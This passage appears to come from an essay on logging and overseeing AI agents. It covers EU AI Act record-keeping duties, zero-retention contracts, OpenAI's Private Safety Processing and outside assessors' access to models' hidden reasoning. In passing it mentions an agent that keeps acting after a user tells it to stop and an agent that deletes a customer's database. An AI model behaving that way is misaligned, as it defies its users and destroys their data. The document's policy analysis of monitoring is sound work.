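OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI cover the items in the table that are easiest to store. They have fields for request settings such as temperature and seed. Their message format can also hold reasoning text, but only what the provider returned, which may be a summary or nothing, and recording message content is optional. The conventions don't define a standard way to store token IDs, caches or activations. An operator can add custom fields for these, but another company's software won't be able to interpret them.

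Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These systems include AI used in hiring, credit decisions and border control, but would not normally include a coding agent that repairs a login test. The records must help people identify risks, monitor the system after release and supervise its operation. The article specifies what to record only for remote biometric identification: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

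None of this mentions a model's reasoning, activations or cache. A regulator could argue that identifying risks sometimes requires reasoning text, but the article refers to events, and a record of messages and tool calls seems to fit that wording.

Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep these logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, but only to the extent that they control the logs. A company that builds a hiring tool on a hosted model doesn't control the withheld reasoning on the model provider's servers. If the company's own files contain an encrypted block of that reasoning, it controls the block, but keeping a block it can't read would do little for the purposes in Article 12.

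These duties do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment, which the National Law Review described in July, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Until the duties apply, operators who store hidden reasoning or activations do so by choice or under a contract.

### Privacy, secrecy and zero retention

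Keeping more data is most justified when harm becomes visible only over time. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives three examples: someone who repeatedly probes the safeguards, accounts that coordinate with each other, and an agent that continues to act after a user tells it to stop. A safety system that examines each exchange separately and then deletes it can miss all three.

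Agents read source code, medical records and private messages, and every additional copy can leak. Stored activations need the same protection as the text they came from. Nikolaou and colleagues showed that someone with the model's weights can reconstruct a prompt from the vectors at one layer, so an operator who deletes a password from the transcript but keeps the cache may still have the password. EU data protection law also bars organizations from keeping personal data longer than their purpose requires, so the chance that a customer's conversations might be useful one day is a weak reason to keep them.

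Many business customers therefore sign zero-retention agreements. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-detection logs for up to 30 days, and these may include prompts and responses. With zero retention, it leaves customer content out of those logs and doesn't store responses, even if a request specifies storage. Encrypted keys and values may stay on its GPU machines for up to 24 hours.

These agreements have exceptions. OpenAI retains images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material. After written notice, it can also make a model ineligible for zero retention for a particular customer. It may then keep encrypted logs that staff cannot review unless the law requires it. To investigate or prevent severe risks, it may instead let staff read content that its classifiers have flagged.

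OpenAI has started testing a compromise called Private Safety Processing. Customer content stays in storage the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage, encrypted with keys that only the customer has. Automated systems look for patterns across related exchanges and report the type and severity of a problem to OpenAI without showing its staff the content. The customer gets the full alert, can investigate it in its own systems, and can send OpenAI evidence if it wants to appeal.

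This arrangement makes the customer's own log more important. A customer that kept no log has no evidence to contest an alert. One that kept only readable messages might not be able to explain why its agent took an action that looked like misuse. A customer that also kept the encrypted blocks could ask OpenAI to examine the reasoning for that run, without letting the company keep every customer's reasoning.

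Reasoning text can help competitors train rival models, so providers have a reason not to send it to every customer. They can still preserve the reasoning from a run under investigation or let a trusted outsider read it on their premises.

### Who can read withheld reasoning

Provider staff have the most direct access, because their company holds the keys to the encrypted blocks. The customer's contract and the company's internal rules determine whether an employee may read the reasoning. OpenAI's description of its abuse logs lists prompts and responses as examples of their content but doesn't mention hidden reasoning. Under a normal zero-retention agreement, staff would usually have no reasoning to read unless the customer sent it back and agreed to a review.

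Anthropic announced in October 2026 that six staff members of METR, an outside assessor, would have access like that of its own employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. If Anthropic's researchers can read a model's raw reasoning, employee-like access should include it, at least for Anthropic's internal runs. That access may not cover customers' conversations, which Anthropic's own staff may not be free to open.

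In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four AI research organizations: METR, Goodfire, Apollo Research and Transluce. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. An assessor can read raw reasoning only if the agreed scope includes it, so the word "embedded" doesn't imply that all four can. OpenAI has given outsiders such access before, when investigators of the Hugging Face incident read the agents' written reasoning.

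Reading reasoning is also different from reading activations. METR's investigators had unusual access to the text of the model's reasoning in that incident, but by then nobody could query the model to recompute its activations. Henry searched their 91-page report and found no mention of activations or interpretability.

These arrangements are for assessing the companies' models and safeguards, so a customer whose agent has deleted a database can't count on METR to read the hidden reasoning behind the deletion. Customers who might need that reasoning should negotiate for it before deployment. The contract could require the provider to preserve the model version and decryption keys after a reported incident, decrypt the relevant blocks for a named assessor, and run a replay if the assessor asks for one. It should also set a deadline for the customer to report the incident, because the provider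 can't preserve a model it has already deleted.
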